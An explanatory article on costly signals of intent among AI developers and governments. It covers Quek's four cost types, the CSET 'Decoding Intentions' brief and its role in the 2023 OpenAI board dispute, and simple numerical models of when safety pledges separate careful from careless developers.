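# Costly signals of intent among AI developers and governments

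## What a costly signal of intent is

A costly signal of intent is a statement or action that makes the sender lose something, either immediately or if the sender later goes back on it, and that can therefore show what the sender means to do. Economists and scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain how people, firms and states come to believe one another when each may have a reason to lie. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies promise to develop their systems safely, governments promise to use them with restraint, and outsiders have to decide how much to rely on those promises.

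Only the developer knows whether it intends to test a new model properly before release. Customers, regulators and competitors can ask, but a developer that plans to skimp on testing gains by giving the same answer as one that does not, because that answer helps it keep customers and avoid inspections. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2021) starts from the problem that a speaker's word alone is not credible once the audience knows the speaker has an incentive to bluff.

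The developer is the *sender*, and anyone who has to judge its intentions is the *audience*. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) includes users, regulators, the public and other developers in that audience. It defines a signal as any observable output that carries information about a company or product, including what the company leaves unsaid or undone. By that definition, a missing test report can be a signal even if the company didn't intend it as one.

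The theory uses the word *type* for what a sender privately is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, defines a type as a set of unobserved characteristics. In the simplest case there are only two types, so a developer is either careful or careless, and a state is either restrained or aggressive.

Suppose that two AI companies each promise to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. One intends to keep the promise, and the other intends to test only when its release schedule allows. If a company loses nothing by making or breaking the promise, the promise is *cheap talk*. The two companies *pool*, meaning that both types send the same signal, and an observer learns nothing from it. A signal *separates* the types when only one of them is willing to send it.

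In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists ensuring that products are safe before public release among the resulting duties. Because all 15 companies accepted the same commitments, a signature alone could not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. The commitments were not necessarily cheap talk, since a company that breaks a public promise to the White House may well lose reputation. But when the penalty for breaking a promise is small, careful and careless companies alike will make it if being believed is worth more to them than the penalty.

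Now suppose the careful laboratory goes further and gives an outside body access to each model for six weeks before release, and lets that body publish its findings. The careful laboratory had planned to spend most of those weeks testing anyway, so it gives up little. The careless one would lose six weeks to its competitors and risk a published finding that stops the release. If it expects to lose more this way than it would gain from being trusted, it will not make the same offer, and the audience can tell the two apart.

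*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026), an article on signaling between states, argues that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one, and that it becomes more credible as the dishonest sender's net cost rises. An expensive gesture with the same costs and benefits for both types of sender does not help the audience tell them apart. Even a good signal usually shifts the odds without settling the matter, because some careless laboratories can afford to send it and some careful ones cannot.

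### Four kinds of cost

The ideas behind the theory come from two papers. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) treated education as a costly signal from job applicants to employers. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) adapted the economics to states and distinguished two methods of signaling. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive from the start. A leader can also tie their own hands by creating *audience costs*, the penalties that voters and others will impose if the leader does not follow through.

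Quek added two kinds of costly signal to the two that earlier work had discussed, sunk costs and tied hands. A sender incurs sunk costs when it sends the signal, whatever it does next. It incurs tied-hands costs later, and only if it fails to follow through. The two kinds therefore differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of signal. Quek named the two new ones installment costs and reducible costs, and tested all four in survey experiments.

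| | The cost falls whatever the sender does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays at the time of the signal | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| The sender pays afterwards | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or monetary penalty if the sender backs down. Taken literally, this definition fits tied hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether it backs down or not. The brief's examples are still a good guide to what each kind looks like in practice.

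*Tied-hands costs* arise only if a laboratory breaks a public commitment, such as one to test its models. Customers may then leave, staff may resign and officials may scrutinize the laboratory more closely.

CSET's examples of *sunk costs* include large investments in testing and evaluation infrastructure. The money is gone whether or not the laboratory later runs the tests. This example arguably belongs partly under reducible costs, since a testing facility makes each later test cheaper, which benefits a laboratory that keeps its word. An unconditional grant to outside safety researchers would be a purer example.

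*Installment costs* fall due in the future, in one payment or in many. As examples, CSET suggests sustained verification of AI systems and accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centers. A laboratory could also sign a five-year contract with an outside monitor and owe the fees however it behaves.

The credibility of a costly signal depends heavily on whether the sender can stop paying. Quek distinguishes installments to which the sender is irrevocably committed from installments that it may later fail to pay in full. An annual budget for a safety team is the second kind, because management can cut it next year. The audience has good reason to discount such a budget unless something else, such as a contract or a public promise, holds the company to it. Quek also notes that a government sinks the cost of a military base when it builds the base, not when it announces it. Similarly,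 a company that announces a large sum for safety research over several years has not yet sunk that cost on the day of the announcement.

The sender pays *reducible costs* at the start and can offset them later by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters for its civilians. The shelters are expensive, but they make war less damaging, so a state that really would fight recovers some of the expense. For AI, CSET suggests investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can more easily inspect and understand. Such models should make the promised tests easier, which offsets part of the expense, but only for a laboratory that runs the tests. The signal is weaker if interpretability also has benefits unrelated to safety, such as helping engineers fix faults, because a careless laboratory would then recover some of the cost too.

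Most real signals combine several of these costs. Quek gives the example of the United States building a nuclear base in a foreign country to show that it will defend that country. Building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. The installments can easily exceed the sunk cost. Quek cites a total of US$384 million for the specialized infrastructure that holds nuclear weapons at existing local airbases, and estimates that maintaining a single NATO nuclear base costs about US$260 million a year. The second figure is rough because it assumes 20 warheads at the base and spreads the cost of the whole American arsenal evenly over its operational warheads. Quek also counts the continuing risk of accident or loss of control among the installments, and an observer may notice that risk more than the money.

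Even troop mobilization, the standard example of a sunk cost, partly ties a state's hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state must pay for mobilization regardless of the outcome, but that mobilization also raises its chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down.

The same categories apply to a laboratory's safety program. The cost of the testing facility is partly sunk and partly reducible, the monitor's fees are installment costs, and the public promise to use both is a tied-hands signal. These signals differ in strength, and a large safety budget may include very little spending that a careless laboratory would be reluctant to match.

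### Resolve and reassurance

Bases, mobilized troops and bomb shelters are all ways of backing up a threat. The older theory is mostly about threats, in which the sender wants to show *resolve*, the willingness to carry the threat out. A laboratory that promises to test its models, or a government that promises not to use AI to endanger another state's survival, is instead offering *reassurance*. It wants to show that it will not do harm.

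Yoder's article explains how signaling resolve differs from signaling reassurance. In a dispute over territory, a state gains by appearing more willing to fight than it is, so the bluffers are the states that would back down. When states try to reassure each other, the bluffers are those with hostile aims, which gain by appearing benign. A cost that deters the first kind of bluffer may not deter the second. In the usual account of resolve, given by the teaching website Game Theory 101, less resolved actors won't send a costly signal because they care less about the issue. But a careless laboratory may care about being believed as much as a careful one does, or even more if public trust allows it to keep cutting corners.

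The four kinds of cost also apply to signals of restraint. Fearon's tied hands make it costly to back down from a fight, whereas Patell and Guest use the term for signals that make it costly to attack. In Quek's example, a state recovers the price of its shelters by fighting. In the version Patell and Guest propose, a state places assets in escrow and recovers them only if it keeps its promise of restraint.

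Reassurance also requires that the audience be unsure of the sender's goals and able to protect itself in a way that leaves the sender worse off. Otherwise, Yoder argues, the sender has no incentive to reassure. By this logic, an AI company has little reason to send a costly signal if its customers cannot switch to another supplier and its regulator has no powers.

Yoder concludes that reassurance is systematically harder than signaling resolve, partly because it can harm an honest sender. A resolved state loses nothing by making a public threat, since it intends to carry the threat out and will never face the penalty for backing down. The main signals of peaceful intent do put honest senders at a disadvantage. A state that reduces its forces, for example, becomes more vulnerable to third parties, however peaceful it is. Honest states are therefore reluctant to send strong signals, and weak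 ones are easy for dishonest states to imitate. The careful laboratory has a similar problem to the extent that six weeks of outside testing delay its release, because competitors that promised nothing can use the time.

Another obstacle is that the audience often cannot tell why the sender acted as it did. States that are bargaining have reason to be frank about which issues matter most to them, because they want concessions on those issues, so even cheap talk can be informative. But a state with hostile aims that wants to reassure others has reason to be vague. Yoder's example is the Soviet Union, which just after the Second World War attributed its conduct in Eastern Europe to insecurity and temporary military necessity.

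Yoder bases the argument on signals that other scholars have described, and accepts that how often states tie hands or sink costs in each setting is an empirical question. Yoder also doesn't claim that reassurance is impossible. But the argument does give reason to be cautious about applying findings on threats to safety pledges.

### Revealing type and changing conduct

A costly signal can show what kind of actor the sender is, or it can change the sender's future incentives. Patell and Guest treat these as two separate ways to make a commitment credible.

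The unconditional grant to safety researchers can only reveal the laboratory's intent, because releasing an untested model is exactly as profitable after the grant as before. The grant is useful to the audience only if a careless laboratory would not have made it. If the audience is wrong about that, the grant does nothing to restrain the laboratory.

A deposit that the laboratory forfeits if it releases an untested model influences its conduct. If the deposit is large enough, even a careless laboratory will run the tests, because skipping them would cost more. The deposit may also reveal intent, since a laboratory that expects to break its promise will be reluctant to put the money down. Quek draws a similar distinction: a sender's gain from a sunk-cost signal depends on its underlying preferences, while its gain from a reducible-cost signal also depends on its later behavior.

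Which approach an audience needs depends on why it distrusts the sender. If the only problem is that outsiders cannot see the sender's motives, revealing them is enough. Patell and Guest observe that it is not enough where the sender will later have an incentive to break its word. A careful laboratory may sincerely promise to test its models and still break the promise when a competitor is about to release a stronger one. The laboratory's type is fixed in the standard models, but in practice it may also change, because people revise their aims and a new chief executive may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

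Patell and Guest also describe *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make the harmful course extremely difficult or impossible. They distinguish these from costly signals because a costly signal leaves the harmful course open and only attaches a penalty to it.

An audience judging the grant therefore needs evidence about the laboratory, such as its past conduct and who now runs it. To judge the deposit, it needs to know who holds the money, who decides whether the laboratory has broken its promise, and whether the sum is larger than the profit from an early release.

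## The 2023 analysis and the OpenAI board crisis

*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. CSET published the brief in October 2023, when Toner was both CSET's director of strategy and a member of the board that controlled OpenAI. One of the brief's case studies compared OpenAI unfavorably with its competitor Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected. His dispute with Toner became one of several grievances behind the board's decision to dismiss him in November.

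### The brief's question and cases

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner asked how policymakers can credibly reveal their own intentions in AI and judge those of others. CSET was concerned that governments and companies competing to deploy AI might misjudge one another and accidentally escalate a dispute. Companies lead much of the AI innovation, and their interests may differ from those of their home governments.

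The brief sorts a wide range of policies into the four kinds of cost. It counts votes in international bodies, as well as public promises, as tied hands, and licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as sunk costs. Some of these examples fit the theory only loosely. When a government requires licenses, companies bear most of the expense. The requirement is therefore better evidence that the government will risk annoying its own industry than that it has sunk a cost itself. A vote in an international body ties a government's hands only if somebody will penalize it for later acting against that vote.

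Two of the three case studies concern governments. One covers military AI and autonomy, and the other covers "democratic AI", meaning systems that embed commitments to human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Promoting democratic AI has costs that the United States may not have planned, since it risks a breach with partners that do not share those values and invites charges of hypocrisy. The third is about companies releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

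CSET advises leaders to make signals part of a wider strategy and to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability. Signals sent at the same time may contradict each other. The brief also recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors, so that each side can learn in advance how the other would interpret them. This advice is based on a literature review and the case studies, which, unlike Quek's survey experiments, cannot measure how much a signal changes an audience's beliefs.

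### The GPT-4 system card and the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a *system card*, a document that describes a model's risks and what its developer has done about them. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers faults such as convincing but false text, and dangerous abilities such as giving better illicit advice than earlier models. It also outlines the safety processes OpenAI used before release. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the card as an example of a company going beyond public statements to show that it meant to develop AI responsibly.

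The card involved several costs. Writing it took staff time, which a careless company could easily afford. The months of testing between the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 and its release were a larger cost, already sunk by the time the card appeared. A frank list of faults also gives critics and regulators material to use against the company, whatever it does next. Finally, a company that has published one card can expect questions if its next model comes without one, which makes it a little harder to stop publishing them.

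OpenAI was much less open about how it had built the model. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training data, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Outsiders could not tell which reason mattered more.

Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received the card well. But Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT about four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, an older model that other customers were already using, which is presumably why the company did not publish comparable safety testing for it. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and some tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane"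 for faster approval. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compare the result to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

If OpenAI did not foresee this reaction, the release was weak evidence about its intentions, since a careful company might also have put a simple chat interface on a model already in circulation. The brief doesn't claim otherwise. It presents the release of ChatGPT as an action that was not meant to reveal intent but overshadowed one that was. Some press accounts were less careful. For example, The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* described the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fueling hype, which is hard to reconcile with the brief's description of the launch as intentionally low-key.

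### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it publicly until March 2023, after ChatGPT. According to the passage The Decoder quotes, the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that Anthropic made its safety commitments more credible by giving up potential revenue. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, which they described as a fixed cost that the sender cannot offset over time.

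That description fits sunk costs equally well, since in Quek's scheme the two differ only in when the sender pays. Anthropic lost revenue with each month it waited. That money was gone for good by the time the company released Claude and outsiders could assess the delay, so this part of the cost looks sunk.

The installment label fits the losses after the delay better than those during it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the decision lost the company the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. A company that enters a market second may lose customers for years, and Anthropic could not stop those losses by changing its behavior. During the delay, however, it could have stopped its losses at any time by releasing Claude. To an observer in 2022, the delay therefore resembled an annual safety budget, which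 is the weaker kind of installment because management can cut it.

Part of the cost may also have been reducible. A reputation for restraint can attract staff and cautious business customers, but it lasts only while the company continues to show restraint. The brief says that Anthropic delayed to promote industry norms, not to recover the lost revenue through a larger market share. But outsiders can't see a company's motive, and the delay would have been a cheap signal for a developer that expected it to pay for itself.

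The size of the loss is also uncertain. Amodei's estimate of what Anthropic lost was made in hindsight and comes from the company sending the signal. A judgment of intent should rest on the loss Anthropic expected when it decided to wait, and in 2022 few people knew how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic may also have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product, a shortage of computing power or fear of embarrassing errors. No direct evidence shows that any of these was decisive, but each could have led a careless company to wait as well.

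In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), a profile of the company, Amodei explains the decision in terms of competition, comparing it to the game in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better by staying silent. The profile adds that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones. If that is right, waiting put the company at a commercial disadvantage and was therefore informative about its intentions, but a careful company would find it hard to keep repeating the signal.

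### The dispute on OpenAI's board

OpenAI was unusual in that an unpaid nonprofit board oversaw the business, with safe development of AI as its chief goal. By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three came from outside the company: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora.

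Altman complained to Toner about the brief after it came out in October. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* quotes an email, seen by the *New York Times*, in which Altman wrote that he and Toner disagreed about the damage and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the brief as academic policy analysis.

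Bloomberg's account of what followed, published in The Star as *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), relies mostly on unnamed people who knew the board's thinking. One of them said Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions. Altman then tried to have her removed. Several people said he privately told directors, wrongly, that their colleagues agreed Toner should resign. According to one, he claimed McCauley had said Toner obviously had to go, a description McCauley disputed.

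An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Altman reportedly admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The Decoder adds that he saw the discussions as normal, healthy debate among directors. People familiar with the later negotiations told Bloomberg that he offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The board hesitated, partly because an apology for one incident could make that incident look like the only reason for his dismissal.

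The directors did have other reasons. One person told Bloomberg that the directors had begun discussing Altman's removal earlier in the autumn, and that senior executives had complained to them about him. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He acknowledged in the deposition that he had relied partly on secondhand information from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and had not checked it with others named in the memo.

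Some observers think the paper was only a pretext. Willison quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. The arithmetic is plausible, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three of the five remaining directors. But Altman would have had a majority only if Sutskever sided with him, and no document from the time confirms this inference about Altman's aims.

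On November 17, 2023, the four other directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no detail. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too, and Altman was back within days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo remained.

The dismissal was a costly act, but the directors had not given staff and investors enough information to interpret it. Pressure from staff is supposed to be one of the penalties for a laboratory that breaks its safety promises. Here staff used that pressure against the board, which was responsible for supervising the chief executive, to get him reinstated.

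When Toner stepped down, she wrote that the directors had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). Her statement undercuts the popular account, in which a safety faction tried to stop a dangerous advance and the brief set out its aims.

### Later accounts and testimony

Toner gave her fullest early account in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her claim that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. She thought the press had overplayed the paper. In her view, the problem was that Altman began lying to other directors to push her out, when the board was already seriously discussing firing him.

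She also said that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If so, even the company's own directors could not properly check the kind of process that the GPT-4 system card described to the public. Toner said that the board also had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch, which had overshadowed the card, and learned about it on Twitter.

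Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, rejected Toner and McCauley's account. They had commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including both women, and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to Taylor and Summers, the lawyers rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. This doesn't directly contradict Toner, whose main complaint was about Altman's honesty. Taylor and Summers were defending a company they now helped to govern, and Toner was defending her own decision.

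Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman, the company and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. In a deposition for the lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said that publishing the brief was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at least at one point. So one of the four directors who dismissed Altman had shared his objection to the paper. Sutskever also thought that the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

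When the case went to trial in 2026, the former directors repeated their main claims under oath. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that, in a video deposition shown to the jury in May, Toner attributed Altman's dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor rather than to any single action. McCauley testified that Altman had misled the board. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, as one example, she said he had falsely told another director that she wanted Toner removed. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts of 2023 because McCauley was testifying by name and under oath about her own views.

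In general terms, Altman denied being dishonest. Musk's lawyer listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled people, and asked for his response. Earlier in the same cross-examination, according to The Mendocino Voice, Altman had said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's side had an obvious interest in this testimony, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. But Musk's claims concerned the company's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the directors about Toner.

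### Praise for a competitor as a signal

Toner co-wrote the brief as a researcher, for policymakers who wanted to understand signals. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Altman was worried about a different audience, regulators, who might see a director criticize OpenAI and conclude that the company had deeper problems. The worry makes sense in terms of signaling, because a director knows more than an outside analyst and normally has reasons to protect the company, so readers may take even mild criticism as a sign of something worse.

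Others at OpenAI suspected a different motive. At the 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and about its links to Anthropic. Sutskever believed that Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, had been associated with both organizations. The questions implied that Toner might favor Anthropic. On that view, she risked little by praising Anthropic, and the praise was evidence of her loyalties more than of either company's attitude to safety. Sutskever testified that he remembered the brief praising Anthropic but could not remember what it had criticized about OpenAI.

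Events after the dismissal added to this suspicion. Sutskever recalled that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. In a public denial quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the other directors as supportive. But at the trial she said that a merger had been worth considering among a set of difficult options (Lopatto, 2026). None of this shows that she wrote the brief to help Anthropic, since the talks came weeks later, in a crisis that she and her co-authors could not have had in mind when they published it.

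CSET had warned in the same brief that not all signals are intentional. Some of Toner's colleagues at OpenAI saw evidence of her own intentions in the few pages on Claude, which were meant as evidence about Anthropic's.

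## When a cost makes a promise believable

Anthropic gave up revenue by holding Claude back. To decide how much to infer from that loss, an observer needs to know its size, how much a careless company would have lost from the same delay, and how much that company would have gained by looking careful. A small model makes the comparison exact, using numbers invented for illustration that put money, reputation and freedom of action on a single scale.

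### A cost paid up front

A careful developer and a careless one are each deciding whether to make a public, unconditional grant to outside safety researchers. The grant would cost either developer the same sum, k. Customers and regulators will trust a developer that makes the grant, and their trust is worth 8 to the careful developer and 5 to the careless one. The careful developer might value trust more because it expects to keep it for years, while the careless one expects an accident to end it.

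Suppose a developer can earn an audience's trust by making a grant of size k, and that trust is worth 8 to a careful developer and 5 to a careless one. If k is 6, the careful developer gains 2 by making the grant and the careless one would lose 1, so only the careful one makes it. If k is 3, both make the grant and the audience learns nothing. If k is 9, neither makes it. The grant can separate the two types only if k is at least what trust is worth to the careless developer and at most what it is worth to the careful one, so between 5 and 8 in this example. Within that range, a larger grant is no more informative than a smaller one.

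If the two values are swapped, so that trust is worth 8 to the careless developer and 5 to the careful one, no grant can separate them. k would have to be at least 8 to deter the careless developer, but at most 5 for the careful one to be willing to make the grant. If trust is worth 8 to each, the only candidate is a grant of exactly 8, and neither developer would gain or lose by making it. A sunk cost that is equal for both types therefore cannot reliably separate them when the careless type gains at least as much from trust as the careful type.

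Yoder describes a similar problem among states whose power is growing. A rising state with hostile aims gains a lot from looking friendly, because stronger states will then leave it alone until it is strong enough to act. In Yoder's example, American observers in the early 2000s could learn little about China's intentions from its cooperation, since even a hostile China would have cooperated to avoid containment and protect its economic growth. At the extreme, where one state might come to dominate all others, Patell and Guest find that sunk costs do not distinguish friendly states from hostile ones at all.

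An action can solve the problem if it costs the careless developer more than the careful one. Quek quotes Spence, who describes the economic version of such a signal as an activity whose cost to the seller varies with the quality of the product. Suppose that six weeks of outside testing costs the careful developer 3 and the careless one 9. Even if trust is worth more to the careless developer, at 8 compared with 5 for the careful one, the careful developer gains 2 by agreeing to the tests and the careless one would lose 1.

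### A pledge with a penalty

A pledge costs nothing on the day a developer makes it. Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release, and gains V if its audience believes the promise. A careless developer gains g by skipping the tests, in time saved and earlier sales. A developer that breaks the promise suffers a penalty h with probability p, so its expected penalty is ph.

The careful developer would run the tests anyway. As long as nobody accuses it falsely, it gains V by pledging and risks nothing. The careless developer has three options:

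- It can pledge and break its word, which is worth V + g − ph.
- It can pledge and keep its word, which is worth V.
- It can decline to pledge and skip the tests openly, which is worth g.

Comparing these gives three possible outcomes. The pledge is *empty* if ph is below both V and g, because the careless developer then does best by making the promise and breaking it. The pledge *binds* if V exceeds g and ph is at least g. In that case the careless developer also pledges, and it runs the tests because skipping them would cost more than it gained. The pledge *separates* the types if g exceeds V and ph is at least V. The careless developer then prefers not to pledge, so anyone who does pledge is careful. (Where two options are worth the same, the developer is assumed to take the honest one.)

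With a penalty of 20, all three outcomes are possible:

| V | g | p | ph | Pledge and break | Pledge and keep | Do not pledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 | Empty |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | Separates |
| 12 | 10 | 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 | Binds |

A pledge is more than empty if the expected penalty is at least the smaller of V and g. When V is 4 and g is 10, an expected penalty of 4 is enough to keep the careless developer from pledging, so p could be as low as 0.2. When V is 12 and g is still 10, the expected penalty has to reach 10, so p must be at least 0.5.

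A pledge can change how a developer behaves (binding) or reveal what type of developer it is (separating). Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, follows Fearon in matching binding with tied hands and separating with sunk costs. In the small model, however, a tied-hands pledge can have either effect, depending on how much the developer gains from being trusted and from skipping the tests.

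An audience should respond differently to a pledge that separates careful developers from careless ones than to a pledge that binds them all. In the first case, the careless developer still skips its tests, but customers and regulators know to avoid it or watch it. If the pledge binds, everyone runs the tests, but the audience cannot tell who would stop if enforcement weakened. In the binding example, if p fell from 0.6 to 0.4, breaking the promise would be worth 14 and keeping it 12.

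Audiences can also turn one outcome into the other. Suppose p is 0.6 and the value of trust, V, is only 4, so the careless developer stays out. If large customers then start buying only from developers that have pledged, and V rises to 12, the careless developer will join and keep its word. Audiences can no longer tell from the pledge who is careful, but more models are tested.

### Detection and false accusations

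The developer weighs the product ph, so the chance of a penalty matters as much as its size. In the example of the empty promise, the expected penalty is 2. Doubling either the penalty to 40 or its chance to 0.2 raises the expected penalty to 4, which is enough to separate the types. An audience with only a 10 percent chance of imposing a penalty would need to threaten a penalty of 100 to bind a developer that gains 10 by skipping the tests. That may be impossible, since a company cannot lose more than it has.

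The chance of a penalty is also lower than the chance that someone notices the breach. An outsider has to learn that the developer skipped the tests, convince others, and find an audience willing to act. If each step has an even chance of succeeding once the previous one has, p is only 0.125, and the expected penalty is 2.5 when the full penalty is 20. Finding an audience willing to act is a particular problem for promises of restraint between states. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all.

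The calculation so far assumes that a careful developer never suffers the penalty, but in practice an audience may wrongly conclude that it broke its word. If this happens with probability q, the pledge is worth V − qh to the careful developer, which will decline to make it if qh is greater than V. With a trust value of 4 and a penalty of 20, a careful developer won't make the pledge if the chance of a false accusation is above 20 percent.

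False accusations also limit how far a larger penalty can make up for poor detection. If V is 4, g is 10, p is 0.1 and q is 0.05, a penalty of at least 40 keeps the careless developer from pledging, but a penalty above 80 deters the careful one as well. Better detection widens this range. If p rises to 0.5 and q stays the same, any penalty from 8 to 80 deters only the careless developer. If the audience is as likely to punish an honest developer as a dishonest one, no penalty can reliably separate them.

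Vague promises make both errors more likely. A developer that promises to test its models "thoroughly" can skip many tests and still claim to have complied, while a developer that tests carefully can be accused by a competitor of falling short. A promise to run named tests and publish the results by a stated date lowers q and raises p.

Patell and Guest raise the same concern about automatic penalties between states. One of their speculative examples is a switch that would cut power to American military data centers if the United States appeared to have struck first. They argue that the larger the penalty, the more certain the state facing it would want to be that an adversary could not manipulate the trigger.

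### What the model leaves out

The model treats trust as all or nothing, but audiences often partly believe a promise. If both careful and careless developers pledge, an observer has no reason to change their estimate of how many are careful, and may still trust them somewhat. But the value of a pledge also depends on who else makes it. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers are careful, and that a pledge is worth 4 if everyone who makes it is careful and proportionately less otherwise. If all 100 pledged, the pledge would be worth only 1.2, which is less than the expected penalty of 2 in the empty example. Careless developers would therefore drop out until 30 of them remained alongside the 30 careful ones, when the pledge would be worth 2. The audience's confidence in each developer that pledged would rise from 30 percent to about 50 percent, so a pledge can carry some information even if many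 careless developers make and break it.

Real developers also have several audiences, which V and h combine. A pledge to delay releases for testing may please regulators and worry investors. The people who reward the promise may not be the ones who can punish a breach. Yoder notes that allies will penalize a state for abandoning cooperation with a third country only under narrow conditions, such as when those allies matter to the state and could credibly leave it.

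In repeated play, if a developer breaks one promise, others may not believe its next one, which adds to h. This should make small breaches less attractive, but it protects less against a large one, because a careless developer can keep its word for years while g is small and break it when g suddenly becomes large.

A penalty that deters careless developers from pledging can still be too small to protect the audience if a developer's type changes after it pledges. Suppose V is 4, g is 10 and ph is 6. Only careful developers pledge, so the audience is right to trust them. If new management that cares less about safety then takes over one of them, the company already has the audience's trust, so it compares only the gain from skipping the tests, 10, with the expected penalty, 6, and breaks its pledge. An expected penalty of 10 or more would have prevented this.

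### Fearon's results on threats

Fearon's model concerns leaders who want to convince other states that they will act on a threat or commitment. In equilibrium, where each side makes its best choice given what the other does, leaders never bluff, meaning they never create or incur costs and then fail to respond when challenged. An empty pledge can occur in the small model because circumstances fix the penalty and the developer can only accept or refuse it, whereas in Fearon's theory leaders choose how strong a signal to send. Yoder explains that resolved leaders should choose the largest possible penalty for backing down, since they never expect to face it, and that a limited signal therefore suggests weakness.

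By the same reasoning, if false accusations are rare, a careful developer that could set its own penalty would make it as large as possible, and a modest penalty would look suspicious. This no longer holds with a 5 percent chance of a false accusation, because every increase in the penalty then makes the pledge less valuable to an honest developer. It would rather offer a penalty of 40 than 80, so a limited penalty doesn't necessarily mean that a developer plans to cheat.

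Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Other scholars have qualified or disputed parts of this account. Slantchev, for example, found that bluffing is possible in equilibrium when military mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands. Fearon himself was puzzled that his model's reason for ruling out bluffs does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

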